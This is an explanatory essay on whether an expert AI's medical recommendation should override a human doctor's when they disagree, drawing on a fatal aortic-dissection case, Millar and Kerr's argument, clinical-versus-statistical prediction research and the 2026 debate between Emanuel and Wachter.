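# Should an expert AI's recommendation override a human expert's when the two disagree?

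## The question, and what counts as a disagreement between experts

Doctors and other experts now work with AI systems, which on some tasks are right more often than the experts are. When a system and an expert recommend different actions, someone has to decide which recommendation to follow, often within minutes, as in emergency medicine.

A 57-year-old woman with high blood pressure arrives at a small rural hospital after half an hour of chest pain that spreads to her back. Her electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows the pattern of a heart attack. The hospital cannot open a blocked artery with a catheter, so the doctor in charge wants to give a clot-dissolving drug at once. An AI system given the same tracing and notes recommends holding the drug and scanning her chest first, because the pain, the blood pressure and a heart murmur also fit a tear in the aorta,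 the body's main artery. Waiting will let more heart muscle die if she is having a heart attack, but the drug can make the bleeding uncontrollable if her aorta has torn.

Everything in this story except the AI happened. *A successfully thrombolysed acute inferior myocardial infarction* (Tsigkas, Kasimis and colleagues, 2011) describes the patient. The doctor gave the drug and her pain eased, but a larger hospital then found a tear in her aorta running from just above the heart down to the pelvis. Surgeons operated, and she died 48 hours later. Doctors often mistake a torn aorta for a heart attack. *Acute aortic dissection* (Asouhidou and Asteri, 2009) reports 15 initial misdiagnoses among 49 such patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, 12 of them as heart attacks. Waiting is also dangerous, whichever diagnosis is right. *Aortic dissection* (Bailey, Bashir and Williams, 2024) puts early deaths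 from an untreated tear at 1 to 2 percent an hour, and the 2011 paper still advises hospitals like the rural one not to postpone the drug unless someone suspects a tear. That advice doesn't help here, because the AI's output points to a tear and the doctor thinks one unlikely. A bedside ultrasound might help, but suppose nobody on the shift can perform one.

It is easy to side with the AI when we know how the case ended. But the roles could be reversed, with the doctor suspecting a tear, the AI recommending the drug, and the patient in fact having a heart attack. Nobody in the room can tell which of the two cases they are facing.

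### Where the question comes from

The question in this form comes from *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, by Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, and Ian Kerr, who was a law professor at the University of Ottawa. They presented the paper on 22 April 2012 at the first We Robot conference (University of Miami School of Law, *We Robot 2012*, 2012), and it became the fifth chapter of Froomkin and Calo's *Robot Law* (2016). They modelled their expert machines on Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the two best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and imagined its successors in hospitals and driverless cars. They concluded that when such a machine has a better record than the human expert, its recommendation should generally prevail.

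The hospital cases were speculative in 2012. According to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans in the loop may worsen outcomes. The same article reported that the American Medical Association insisted that physicians stay in the loop. Doctors who go against an AI may also face greater legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that mock jurors sided against radiologists more often when an AI had disagreed with them than when it had agreed.

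### What makes an AI an expert

Millar and Kerr use *co-robotics* for any situation in which human and robot experts work alongside each other. They use "robot" loosely, to include systems like Watson, which was a roomful of servers, so "AI" is the plainer word for most of what they mean.

Millar and Kerr define an *expert AI* as a system that strong evidence shows to do a well-defined expert task better, on average, than the average human expert. Because the definition ties expertise to a task, a system can be an expert at reading electrocardiograms but not at judging which risks a patient would accept. The definition also requires evidence. For driverless cars, Millar and Kerr would have experts agree in advance on how much better a car's safety record must be than the average driver's. Without such evidence, the doctor faces the easier question of whether to trust an unproven machine.

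The definition of an expert AI uses the word "average" twice, so it doesn't guarantee that the AI is better than a particular doctor on a particular patient. The AI's *average record* is the share of all tested cases in which it was right, so a system with an excellent record can still do badly on some unusual kind of patient. The AI is also compared with the average human expert, and the doctor on duty may be better or worse than average. A cardiologist with thirty years of practice might beat an expert AI at its own task, and the AI would still meet the definition.

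Millar and Kerr also resist calling such a system a tool. They borrow from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who locate expertise in tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do without being able to state the rules. Collins noticed that scientists who try to repeat an experiment from its published method usually fail until they have worked beside someone who has done it. Millar and Kerr suggest that Watson offers a weak parallel, since its programmers could read every line of the code and still not predict its answers, so the written rules don't fully explain its success. They add that this doesn't mean Watson has desires or understanding.

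The question of who should decide doesn't depend on this parallel. A doctor can be wrong to ignore a thermometer, even though a thermometer isn't a colleague. The doctor has reason to rely on it because of its track record, and would have just as much reason to rely on a perfectly predictable system with the same record.

### Slips, malfunctions and real disagreements

Millar and Kerr set aside computer failures that any competent person can spot. Their example is Watson's most famous mistake, which they describe as calling Toronto a US airport, though IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* gives slightly different details. The category was US cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The correct response was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the five question marks indicating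 its low confidence. On ordinary clues, Watson stayed silent unless its confidence was high enough, but the final round has no buzzer, so it had to answer.

A human expert should obviously reject an answer like that, and we don't need a theory of authority to say so. Millar and Kerr are interested in cases where each side has a rationale and neither is plainly in error. A *disagreement case* is therefore one in which the AI and the human expert recommend different actions and neither is plainly malfunctioning or careless. Both versions of the story about the woman with chest pain are disagreement cases, because a competent expert could make either recommendation from the same notes.

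Malfunctions are harder to tell apart from real disagreements at the bedside than in theory. Millar and Kerr admit that obvious mistakes are difficult to identify in the moment, and that people on both sides of a disagreement tend to think the evidence "clearly" supports them. A doctor who believes the AI has just made an error as obvious as the Toronto one may be right, or may have missed something. Nor does every AI error involve a malfunction. Millar and Kerr point out that investigators may later find a real mistake in a system's reasoning but no bug to fix, because the same algorithm performs well nearly everywhere else. They compare this to inexperience in a human. Setting malfunctions aside therefore removes the easy cases, but a doctor must still judge, under pressure, whether a particular case is one of them.

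Millar and Kerr also limit the question to *time-sensitive decisions*, which somebody must make before the experts can properly compare reasons. They expect relatively little trouble when the experts can sit down and discuss their reasons. In a time-sensitive case, the doctor knows that the AI disagrees but must act before finding out why.

### What to believe, what to do, and who decides

"Should the doctor defer to the AI?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

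One question is about belief. Given everything the doctor knows, including the AI's output, how likely is it that this patient's aorta has torn? Philosophers have written about how far to trust someone more reliable than oneself, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a strict version for machines, called AI preemptionism, in which users should replace their own reasons with the AI's output. The looser alternative is to add the output to the reasons they already have.

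Settling the belief question doesn't yet settle what to do. Call the probability of a tear *p*, the harm of giving the drug to a patient with a tear *L*, and the harm of making a heart attack patient wait for it *D*. Holding the drug is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is nine times *D*, which makes the threshold 10 percent. A doctor who puts the chance of a tear at 15 percent should withhold the drug, despite thinking this is very probably a heart attack. If the AI puts the chance at 60 percent, the two differ widely on the diagnosis but recommend the same thing, so this is not a disagreement case. They can also agree on the diagnosis and recommend opposite actions. Suppose both put the chance at 15 percent, but the doctor judges *L* to be only four times *D*, which raises the doctor's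 threshold to 20 percent. The doctor would then give the drug, and the AI would still withhold it. The AI's diagnostic record, however good, has no bearing on this dispute, which is about how bad each outcome would be.

*Decision authority* is the right to have others follow one's recommendation when another expert disagrees. A hospital normally assigns it for a whole class of cases, before anyone knows which expert will be right in each. So a doctor can hold decision authority and still be wrong to ignore the AI in a particular case, just as a senior physician can be wrong to ignore a junior one. A hospital could also give the AI authority knowing that some patients will do worse as a result.

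To *override* is to act against the other expert's recommendation, which either the human or the AI can do. For example, if a doctor recommends injecting a drug and the AI recommends against it, the doctor overrides the AI by injecting the drug, and the AI overrides the doctor if its recommendation keeps the drug cabinet locked.

People who agree on the belief question can disagree about authority. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but hold that human clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions. These two views are compatible. Millar and Kerr infer the machine's authority from its record, and most of the dispute is about whether that inference is as direct as they think.

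### Advice, veto and automatic action

Authority also comes in degrees. Engineers have been sorting them for decades, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, lists ten levels, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts with no human intervention. For disagreements between experts, three arrangements matter most:

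- **The AI advises.** A message on the screen recommends a scan before the drug. The doctor reads it, or doesn't, and does what seems best.
- **The AI's choice stands unless a human vetoes it.** The system orders the scan and locks the drug cabinet, and the doctor has, say, sixty seconds to cancel.
- **The AI acts with no veto.** The cabinet stays locked until the scan is done, whatever the doctor thinks.

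A determined doctor can get the same result whether the AI only advises or the doctor holds a veto over it. The two rules differ when the doctor is busy, unsure or out of the room, because advice takes effect only if a human acts on it, while a recommendation subject to veto takes effect unless a human stops it. The hospital can also decide what a veto requires. If any reason is enough, the doctor still has final authority. If the doctor must have a specified kind of reason, such as a finding that never reached the system, the rule is one of *selective override*, and the AI has decision authority in every case where the doctor lacks such a reason.

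The FAA standard recommends that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action. Under that rule, the AI in the rural hospital could only show its message on the screen. But the same chapter also advises designers to automate only what machines do well and not to automate what humans do better. These two recommendations are hard to reconcile for an expert AI in an emergency department, which does a high-risk task better than humans do.

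### Four outcomes, in numbers

An example shows how much the choice between these arrangements matters. Suppose an AI and a human expert each answer a yes/no question, such as whether to give the drug now, for 100 patients. The AI is right for 90 of them and the human for 70. These figures come from a passing remark by Millar and Kerr, in which the robot is right nine times out of ten and the human "tends to score a seven". Millar and Kerr apply the remark to cases where the two disagree, but on a yes/no question exactly one of two disagreeing experts is right, so their success rates in those cases must add up to 100 percent. The figures only make sense as averages over all cases, agreements and disagreements together.

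If their errors are also independent, the human is just as likely to be wrong about a patient the AI gets right as about one it gets wrong. The human is then right about 70 percent of each group, or 63 of the 90 patients the AI gets right and 7 of the 10 it gets wrong. That leaves 27 patients only the AI gets right and 3 that both get wrong.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
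| **AI right** | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The AI and the human agree about 66 patients, rightly about 63 and wrongly about 3. Who holds decision authority makes no difference to these patients. Millar and Kerr pass over both kinds of agreement quickly for much the same reason, though the 3 shared mistakes show that a human who agrees with a good AI can still be wrong. The whole argument concerns the other 34 patients. Only the AI is right about 27 of them, and only the human is right about the other 7.

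The table assumes for convenience that the two experts' errors are independent. Real experts, human or AI, tend to get the same difficult patients wrong, and any such overlap changes the numbers in the table even if the 90 and the 70 stay the same. Restricting the question to yes or no is also a simplification. WRVO (2026), covering a study in *Science*, describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the medication is failing, while the AI's output points to heart inflammation from lupus, an autoimmune disease. The AI is correct in that example, but the cause could have been something neither had named. With more than two possible answers, the experts can also disagree about the 3 patients they both get wrong. That would bring the total number of disagreements to as many as 37, and following either expert would not help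 those 3 patients.

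## The case for letting the AI's recommendation decide

In the example of 100 patients, a hospital that always followed the AI would treat 90 correctly, compared with 70 if it always followed the doctor. Millar and Kerr build on this sort of arithmetic, but they present their conclusion as a requirement of good professional practice.

### Millar and Kerr's argument, step by step

With its steps numbered, the argument goes like this:

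1. Evidence-based practice requires an expert to choose the option that the best available evidence says is most likely to succeed.
2. An expert AI is by definition better at its task, on average, than the average human expert. So when the two disagree, the AI's recommendation is the option most likely to succeed.
3. Before anyone knows the outcome, a disagreement in which the AI is right looks the same as one in which it is wrong.
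4. So a human who overrides the AI and turns out to be right was lucky, and luck can't justify letting humans override.

They conclude that the AI should generally have decision authority.

The argument starts with evidence-based medicine. Millar and Kerr take their definition from a 1996 article by David Sackett and colleagues, who described it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. Millar and Kerr call the force of such evidence its "normative pull". They compare a doctor who ignores an expert AI to a pharmacist who recommends something less effective than acetaminophen for a high fever.

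Sackett's definition supports Millar and Kerr less than it seems to, because it also includes the clinician's expertise, alongside research evidence, as part of a good decision. A doctor could therefore quote it in defence of overriding the AI. Millar and Kerr could reply that the clinician's expertise matters only because it helps patients, and that it should give way when it doesn't. I find no fault in that as an argument about the purpose of evidence-based medicine, but it goes further than the definition they quote.

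The phrase "most likely to succeed" also ignores that some mistakes are worse than others, as with the clot-dissolving drug. The rule should be to choose the option with the best expected outcome, which weighs each possible result by how likely it is and how much it matters. Millar and Kerr can accept this change, but it raises the standard of proof for the AI. Someone has to show that patients do better when doctors follow the system's recommendations, not just count its correct diagnoses.

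Step 2 is an inference from which adviser is right more often to which option is better. Unlike a drug trial, which compares two treatments, an AI's record compares two sources of advice. The inference is reasonable when we know only who made each recommendation, just as we would trust the weather forecaster who has been right more often. But a doctor usually knows more than that, having examined the patient and formed their own reasons. The inference also requires that neither the doctor nor the patient is unusual enough to make the averages misleading.

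Millar and Kerr note in a footnote that once people can no longer understand how a system reaches its recommendations, its success rate is the only evidence in its favour. A success rate can still justify relying on the system, since medicine often uses treatments, such as acetaminophen, that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But the case for letting the system decide then depends entirely on how good its record is.

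Step 3 is the most vulnerable. Millar and Kerr write that "both choices look identical" at the moment of decision, meaning that only the AI's record gives anyone a systematic reason to prefer one side. That is true of only some disagreements. If the doctor notices that the AI has analysed the wrong patient's electrocardiogram, the doctor has a good reason to reject the recommendation before anyone knows the outcome.

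### Moral luck

The fourth step relies on *moral luck*, a term from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. It describes cases where our moral judgment of people depends on things they didn't control. In the standard example, two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who runs in front of the car. Most of us blame that driver far more, although the other behaved just as badly.

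Millar and Kerr argue that a good outcome does not show that overriding the AI was a good decision. Two doctors might override the same AI on the same kind of hunch, and one patient might recover while the other dies. If the doctors had equally good reasons, the first doctor's decision was no better than the second's, and the AI's record suggests that both took poor risks.

Millar and Kerr go too far in saying that successful overrides are "always" cases of moral luck, since the doctor who spots the wrong electrocardiogram isn't merely lucky to be right. Their more careful objection is that an occasional success gives no "systematic criterion" for getting the best outcomes. That is a good argument against letting doctors override whenever they like, but it doesn't rule out selective override if someone can state the criterion in advance and show that doctors who use it do better than the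 AI alone.

### The doctor who thinks the evidence is clear

Millar and Kerr consider an emergency physician who thinks their evidence against the AI's recommendation is "clearly" better than the evidence for it. They reply that this claim can't settle who is right, since both sides can usually make it. When two human doctors disagree, we might side with a senior physician over a much less experienced one because the senior physician gets good results more consistently. By the same standard, we should side with an expert AI over the human. Millar and Kerr therefore think that even limited permission to override the AI on "clear" evidence would go against evidence-based practice.

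This reply shows that feeling certain isn't enough, but it doesn't show that certainty is uninformative. Suppose a hospital found that its doctors were right in 80 percent of the disagreements in which they felt certain, but in only 20 percent of the rest. The hospital would have an evidence-based reason to let doctors override the AI when they feel certain. Millar and Kerr offer no data on whether real doctors show this pattern.

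Millar and Kerr also consider how a doctor could defend the decision to the patient afterwards. A doctor who followed the AI can point to its record even if the patient did badly, but one who overrode it and was wrong has no comparable defence. Millar and Kerr accept that people may forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's, a possibility raised in Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. But they don't think this justifies a rule that harms more patients.

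### What Millar and Kerr concede

They qualify their conclusion in several ways, including by saying that overriding an expert AI is ethically problematic *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Other things are often not equal. For example, a patient may refuse the treatment that the AI recommends, and the AI's record at diagnosis is no reason to ignore that refusal. But anyone who wants the human expert to decide still has to say what makes the case different.

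Millar and Kerr also allow that humans may need to stay in the loop early on, as a fail-safe against egregious errors. This is hard to reconcile with their reply to the emergency physician, because a human fail-safe is useful only if the human can recognise an egregious error in time, which Millar and Kerr admit is difficult. They don't say when the early period should end.

The largest gap, which they admit in their conclusion, is that they gave "little thought" to how humans might keep some control alongside machines that make decisions, and to why that might be good. They add that one of the two authors is "deeply sympathetic" to fictional doctors like Gregory House, who would trust intuition over the machine.

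### Formulas against clinicians, 1928 to 2000

Millar and Kerr assume that expert AIs will exist and ask what would follow. Psychologists had already spent decades comparing experts with much simpler systems. The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early results in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He wanted to know whether an expert who thinks over a set of facts about a person predicts better than a formula that combines those facts in a fixed way. He called the expert's method clinical and the formula's method statistical.

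The oldest of these comparisons, described by Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his offence and his age, and counted how many were favourable to predict whether he would succeed on parole. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. According to extracts from Meehl's book in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists also left out doubtful cases, while the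 count covered everyone.

Extra information didn't necessarily help the experts. In a study by Theodore Sarbin, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota by putting each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers, plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The two methods did about equally well for women. For men, the equation's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match.

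In 1954, Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies comparing a formula's predictions with those of clinicians, depending on which he included. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie. At the time, Meehl thought it too early for a sweeping generalisation, because almost all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and some included little information about how skilled their clinicians were.

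Later reviews strengthened the evidence for the generalisation. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* in 1989 that nearly 100 studies had compared statistical and clinical prediction, and that the statistical method had equalled or beaten the clinical one in virtually all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) is the most systematic review. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. The reviewers searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that tested both methods on health or human behaviour, and found 136 that met their criteria. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people, and the clinicians had to have at least as much information as the formula, though in most of the studies they had more.

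In summarising the results, Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 percent correct against 50 percent.

| Result | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 |

The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had no obvious feature in common, so a hospital couldn't use them to identify a kind of case to reserve for humans. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with the formula. Grove and colleagues report that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews, where one might expect humans to have the advantage.

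These results support Millar and Kerr's second step, but it matters how ties are counted. Grove and Meehl count them in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That is sensible for a parole board with thousands of files, but in an emergency department a tie gives no medical reason to prefer the AI to the doctor.

### "My patient is unique"

Grove and Meehl also answer objections that doctors still make. One is from clinicians who see no conflict because they use both formulas and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a dental school applicant. A formula predicts that the applicant will do well, and the admissions committee predicts the opposite. The school can't both admit and reject the applicant, so it has to decide which prediction to follow. Hospitals face the same choice when an AI and a doctor disagree about a drug.

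Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor treats an individual. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and must choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will pull the trigger only once, so statistics can guide a single decision. The example is less helpful for deciding which group's statistics to use, because a patient belongs to many groups at once, and the AI may do well in one and badly in another.

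Some clinicians accept the statistics but think they are better than average. Grove and Meehl suppose that only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be one of them may be right, but needs a track record to prove it, and a hospital shouldn't accept the claim without one. This requirement fills part of the gap in Millar and Kerr's second step, which compares the AI only with the average expert.

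Meehl himself accepted that a human should reject a formula's prediction in light of a rare, decisive fact that the formula lacks, such as a broken leg in someone predicted to go to the cinema. Most of these studies also compared a formula alone with clinicians alone, so they don't show what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer and can change it. In one early study that did test this, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students, and those who already knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula by itself. The difference was only borderline significant, according to Pollock's extracts.

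### Does a supervising doctor make a good AI worse?

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make a much broader version of this claim in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the *JAMA* essay of August 2026. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than doctors and AI together, so a doctor who checks the AI's work for errors will probably make care worse. They discuss five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. According to Owens, they expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" real medical workflows by 2030.

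Millar and Kerr thought that a human fail-safe might be necessary at first. Emanuel and his co-authors go further and think that the fail-safe itself can cause harm. Emanuel explained why in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). If an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a doctor who reviews its recommendations has far more chances to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one.

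We can make this precise for a yes/no question. Let *a* be the share of patients the AI gets right. Let *c* be the share of its wrong recommendations that the doctor reverses, and *f* the share of its right recommendations that the doctor reverses. The doctor improves on the AI only when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*, which is the same as *c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. If all mistakes are equally serious, a doctor who corrects half of its 100 errors does more good than harm as long as she wrongly reverses fewer than 50 good recommendations. Now suppose the AI is right about 999. Even if the doctor is sure to catch the one error, a single wrong reversal would cancel the benefit. So a doctor who improves on the first AI's decisions can do harm by overruling the second, even though her skill hasn't changed.

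The calculation doesn't prove that doctors will make the AI's decisions worse. A doctor who reverses a recommendation only after finding something like a mislabelled electrocardiogram might almost never be wrong to do so. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes two reasons Emanuel and his co-authors give for expecting doctors to make the decisions worse. People often distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts show this *algorithm aversion* most strongly. It would raise *f*. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose their own skills, which would lower *c*. Researchers have already found this loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

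The argument also draws on two reviews of experiments on humans working with AI. The first, from 2024, pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but adding AI improved it when the human was better alone. The second, from 2025, covered 52 clinical studies and found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Only the 2024 review directly supports the claim that doctors worsen the results of a better-performing AI, because the teams in the 2025 review may have done just as well as AI alone.

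Chess has been offered as a precedent for letting the AI decide. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 chess programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs. But a chess program has the full position, while a medical AI may lack something the doctor has seen or heard, so the doctor can help in a way that a chess player can't.

### How good is the evidence that AI is better?

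The essay's main claim is conditional on AI being consistently better than doctors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reviewed all the articles comparing doctors with AI since January 2024, a start date they chose to capture the best recent models. They describe this method in a reply published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) by the physician Robert Wachter, who thinks they undervalue what doctors do beyond diagnosis.

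Some of the differences they found are very large. Medical Economics gives these examples:

- Physicians assessed Google's medical AI, AMIE, and human doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated the AI favourably 97 percent of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50 percent for the doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internists managed 15.9 percent on 302 of them.
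- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

The Microsoft comparison didn't let doctors look things up or ask a colleague, as they normally would with a puzzling patient, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with ordinary hospital care. All three examples, like most of the research, start from simulated consultations or written cases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, lists similar comparisons and warns that they don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol said the essay's thesis "remains unproven" for this reason.

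Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and blame it partly on liability, regulatory and payment rules that make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. They also cite a few recent studies in which doctors did as well as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features. But most of the studies they reviewed didn't test reasoning models, the more capable systems that appeared from late 2024, so the results may understate what current AI can do.

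Some evidence comes from real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 patient visits. An AI interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment, and a doctor with access to that recommendation then saw the patient. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This study comes closer to the question of who should decide, because the doctors had the chance to improve on the AI's advice. But they may not always have read that advice before making their own recommendations, so the study doesn't show how often deliberately overriding the AI did harm.

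A fair comparison must also count doctors' mistakes. Wachter's correspondents cite an estimate of 12 million misdiagnoses a year. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that researchers need those data to compare doctors with AI. Without them, it is also harder to show that the AI is an expert in Millar and Kerr's sense.

Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. Anyone can check the calculation about *c* and *f*, so these interests matter more for the literature review, where readers depend on the authors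 to select and describe the studies fairly.

### A duty to follow the better system

The *JAMA* paper mostly addresses the people who run and regulate health care. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), the philosophers Bjerring and Busch consider the individual doctor. They argue that if an AI were more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than human practitioners, the doctor would have a *prima facie* obligation to bring their medical verdicts into line with the AI's. Such an obligation is real, but something more important can outweigh it.

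Proponents argue that doctors have both an epistemic and a professional obligation to defer to a more reliable AI. Anyone who wants true beliefs has reason to follow the more reliable source, and patients rely on doctors for the best available judgment, whether or not it is the doctor's own.

Bjerring and Busch argue that relying on a system whose reasoning nobody can meaningfully explain conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctors and patients make decisions together, and they don't conclude that doctors should always follow the AI. Other critics question whether doctors have an obligation to follow it. *Relational ethics and structural epistemic injustice of AI* argues that AI-based decision support may leave out knowledge such as what a patient values and how they live with an illness.

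## The case for leaving the last word with the human expert

In an August 2026 post titled "On Straw Men and Doormen", Robert Wachter conceded to Emanuel and his co-authors that AI will often outperform humans at diagnosis and management when it starts from "a curated set of facts", and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But real patients don't arrive with curated facts. Wachter published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler in his newsletter on 2 September.

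### Someone has to find the facts

Many tests of medical AI begin with a written case, so someone has already questioned the patient and chosen which details to include. In the rural hospital, the AI suspected a torn aorta partly because of a heart murmur and pain that spread to the back. Someone had to listen to the woman's chest, ask where the pain went and write down the findings. If the notes had said only "chest pain", the AI might have recommended the clot-dissolving drug too. Doctors call the summary they build from such details a *problem representation*. Even a system that reasons perfectly can give dangerous advice if that summary is bad.

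Wachter argued that patients usually don't know which details matter, so a doctor has to draw them out. He cited an Oxford experiment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios describing an illness at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the illness and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

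| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chatbots alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the chatbots** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition and about as well at choosing care.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations on average, compared with 95 percent when they were given the full scenario. Users had often left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of what the chatbot needed. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often didn't include it in their final answer, so under 35 percent of final answers contained one.

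Only the fall from 95 to 69 percent supports Wachter's point about gathering facts. The further fall is closer to evidence against giving an untrained person the last word, though the users had a hard job because the chatbots offered about two conditions per conversation and only a third of their suggestions were right. A doctor would presumably choose better among them.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the Oxford experiment "just a bad study". They point out that the participants were reading about someone else's symptoms and passing them on, rather than describing their own. A scenario might describe the worst headache of a person's life, and the participant might type "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler think someone who had the headache would say how bad it was, and would repeat it when the AI asked.

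This is a fair criticism of the design, but we can't tell from it which way the results are biased. A patient knows their own pain better than someone reading a scenario does, but may also be frightened or confused. Bean and colleagues note that written scenarios leave out the stress of a real emergency. The participants also weren't to blame for every failure. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old, and they weren't built to take a medical history.

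Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer the evidence from AMIE, Google's medical AI, which did its own questioning. Specialist physicians rated it well above the doctors it was compared with, both for drawing out the main complaint and for other parts of the questioning. For asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body, they rated AMIE favourably 88 percent of the time and the doctors 35 percent. For asking about medication, the figures were 68 and 45 percent. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that AI gathers information better than physicians do.

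The original paper, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), doesn't quite support this. It tested whether AMIE diagnosed patients better because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. AMIE produced diagnoses from the doctors' conversations as well as its own. The two sets were about equally accurate, and both were better than the doctors' diagnoses. The researchers concluded that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at acquiring information and better at interpreting it. The specialists may have preferred AMIE's questions, but those questions didn't lead to better diagnoses.

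That result still damages Wachter's argument. If an AI can question a patient as productively as a doctor can and then reason better about the answers, the doctor's questions are no reason to give the doctor the last word. But the 20 doctors in the study were typing to actors through an unfamiliar chat window, and they couldn't examine anyone, hear a voice or see a face. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses got worse when the patient had low English literacy. Basu (2026) complains in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that systems which are good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack fail the woman who says only that she is "just off". Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence on this point is probably the Zeltzer study, in which the AI interviewed real patients, though online rather than in an emergency department.

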